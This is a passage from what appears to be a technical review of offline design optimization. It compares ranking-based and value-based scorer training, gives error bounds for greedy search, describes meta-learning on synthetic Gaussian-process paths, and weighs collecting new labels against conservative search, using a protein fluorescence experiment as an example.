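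The paper argues that training on rankings works better than training on values when good and bad designs have similar values, the scorer ranks the training data well, and the distribution shift is moderate. It bases this conclusion on a comparison of two upper bounds on error, one for each approach. The bound for training on values has no term for the mismatch between the data and the best designs, so the comparison can't show which approach is better when that mismatch is large.

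Caution is still necessary when a scorer ranks designs better. Suppose one bad design in 1,000 outranks every good one, and the scorer ranks the rest correctly. The ranking error is only 0.1 percent, but a search over all the designs still returns a bad one. Training on rankings also leaves the scale of the predictions arbitrary. If the designer doubles every score, a penalty of the same size has half the effect, so the designer has to rescale the scores before choosing a penalty.

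Qian and colleagues, whose theorems require the scorer to be accurate only along the search's path, also calculate how much small errors there can worsen the result. One theorem covers a greedy search that builds a set by repeatedly adding the item that raises the score most. It applies when each item adds less as the set grows. With exact values, a search for ten items is guaranteed to reach at least 65 percent of the best possible value. If the scorer can be off by 5 percent on every set the search examines, the guarantee falls to 42 percent. For 100 items, an error of 1 percent lowers it from 63 to 31 percent.

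Short searches are safer because the losses build up with each step. The scorer must also be accurate on the options the search rejects, since an error there could have changed the choice. But the designer can't check this without the true objective. Qian and colleagues describe the theory as motivation for their practical method, not as proof that it works.

A search that climbs by gradients needs accurate slopes. Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, build on a method that trains the scorer to match differences between designs' values:

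((y′ − y) − (f̂(x′) − f̂(x)))².

In their version, the predicted difference is the integral of the scorer's gradient along the line from x to x′. If two designs have true values of 3 and 5, predictions of 103 and 105 have no error by this measure.

As with conservative objective models, a penalty redirects a gradient search only if it lowers scores more in some directions than in others. A penalty that grows with distance from the data can turn the search back toward the data.

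Fadhel and colleagues found that gradient errors grow considerably when data are scarce. They therefore use Gaussian processes to generate artificial search paths, much as ROOT does, and train the scorer on these paths before fine-tuning it on the real data. They aim to guide the search through unfamiliar regions instead of keeping it out of them. This relies on the true objective being reasonably smooth. If it isn't, the artificial paths could make the scorer confidently wrong.

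### Collecting new labels instead

New measurements can correct the scorer's errors, whereas a tighter constraint only avoids them. In the two-group example, the cautious search returns a familiar candidate worth 3.2. The designer could also measure the ten highest-scoring candidates in group B and keep the best candidate overall.

| Average true value in group B | Cautious search | Best of the ten from B | Value kept |
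|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.2 | about 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.2 | about 5.3 | 5.3 |

Ten tests show whether group B is good or bad. If it is bad, the designer loses only those tests. If it is good, the gain is about 2.1, which the designer could not have achieved under any constraint that kept the search within group A.

The protein experiments give some evidence that more labels can replace a tighter constraint. With 96 or 192 training proteins, many of the intervals at λ = 6 were uninformative because they covered the whole range of brightness. With 384, the intervals were narrower, and λ = 6 became a reasonable choice for blue fluorescence. But these labels came from random proteins, not the ones the search proposed, and the experiment had only one round of design, so it doesn't measure how much true brightness each further round would add. Labels from the region the search moves toward would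 probably help more, because they correct the errors that the search would otherwise exploit.

Collecting new labels is a poor substitute for a conservative search when tests are slow or a bad candidate could do serious harm. Fannjiang and Park note that Bayesian optimization typically aims to find the best design over many rounds. A laboratory may have time for only one or two rounds and need the next batch to succeed. Their method can include Bayesian optimization among the options it evaluates, so a designer can choose a setting that is likely to succeed in this round, then loosen it in the next round if the new labels justify it.
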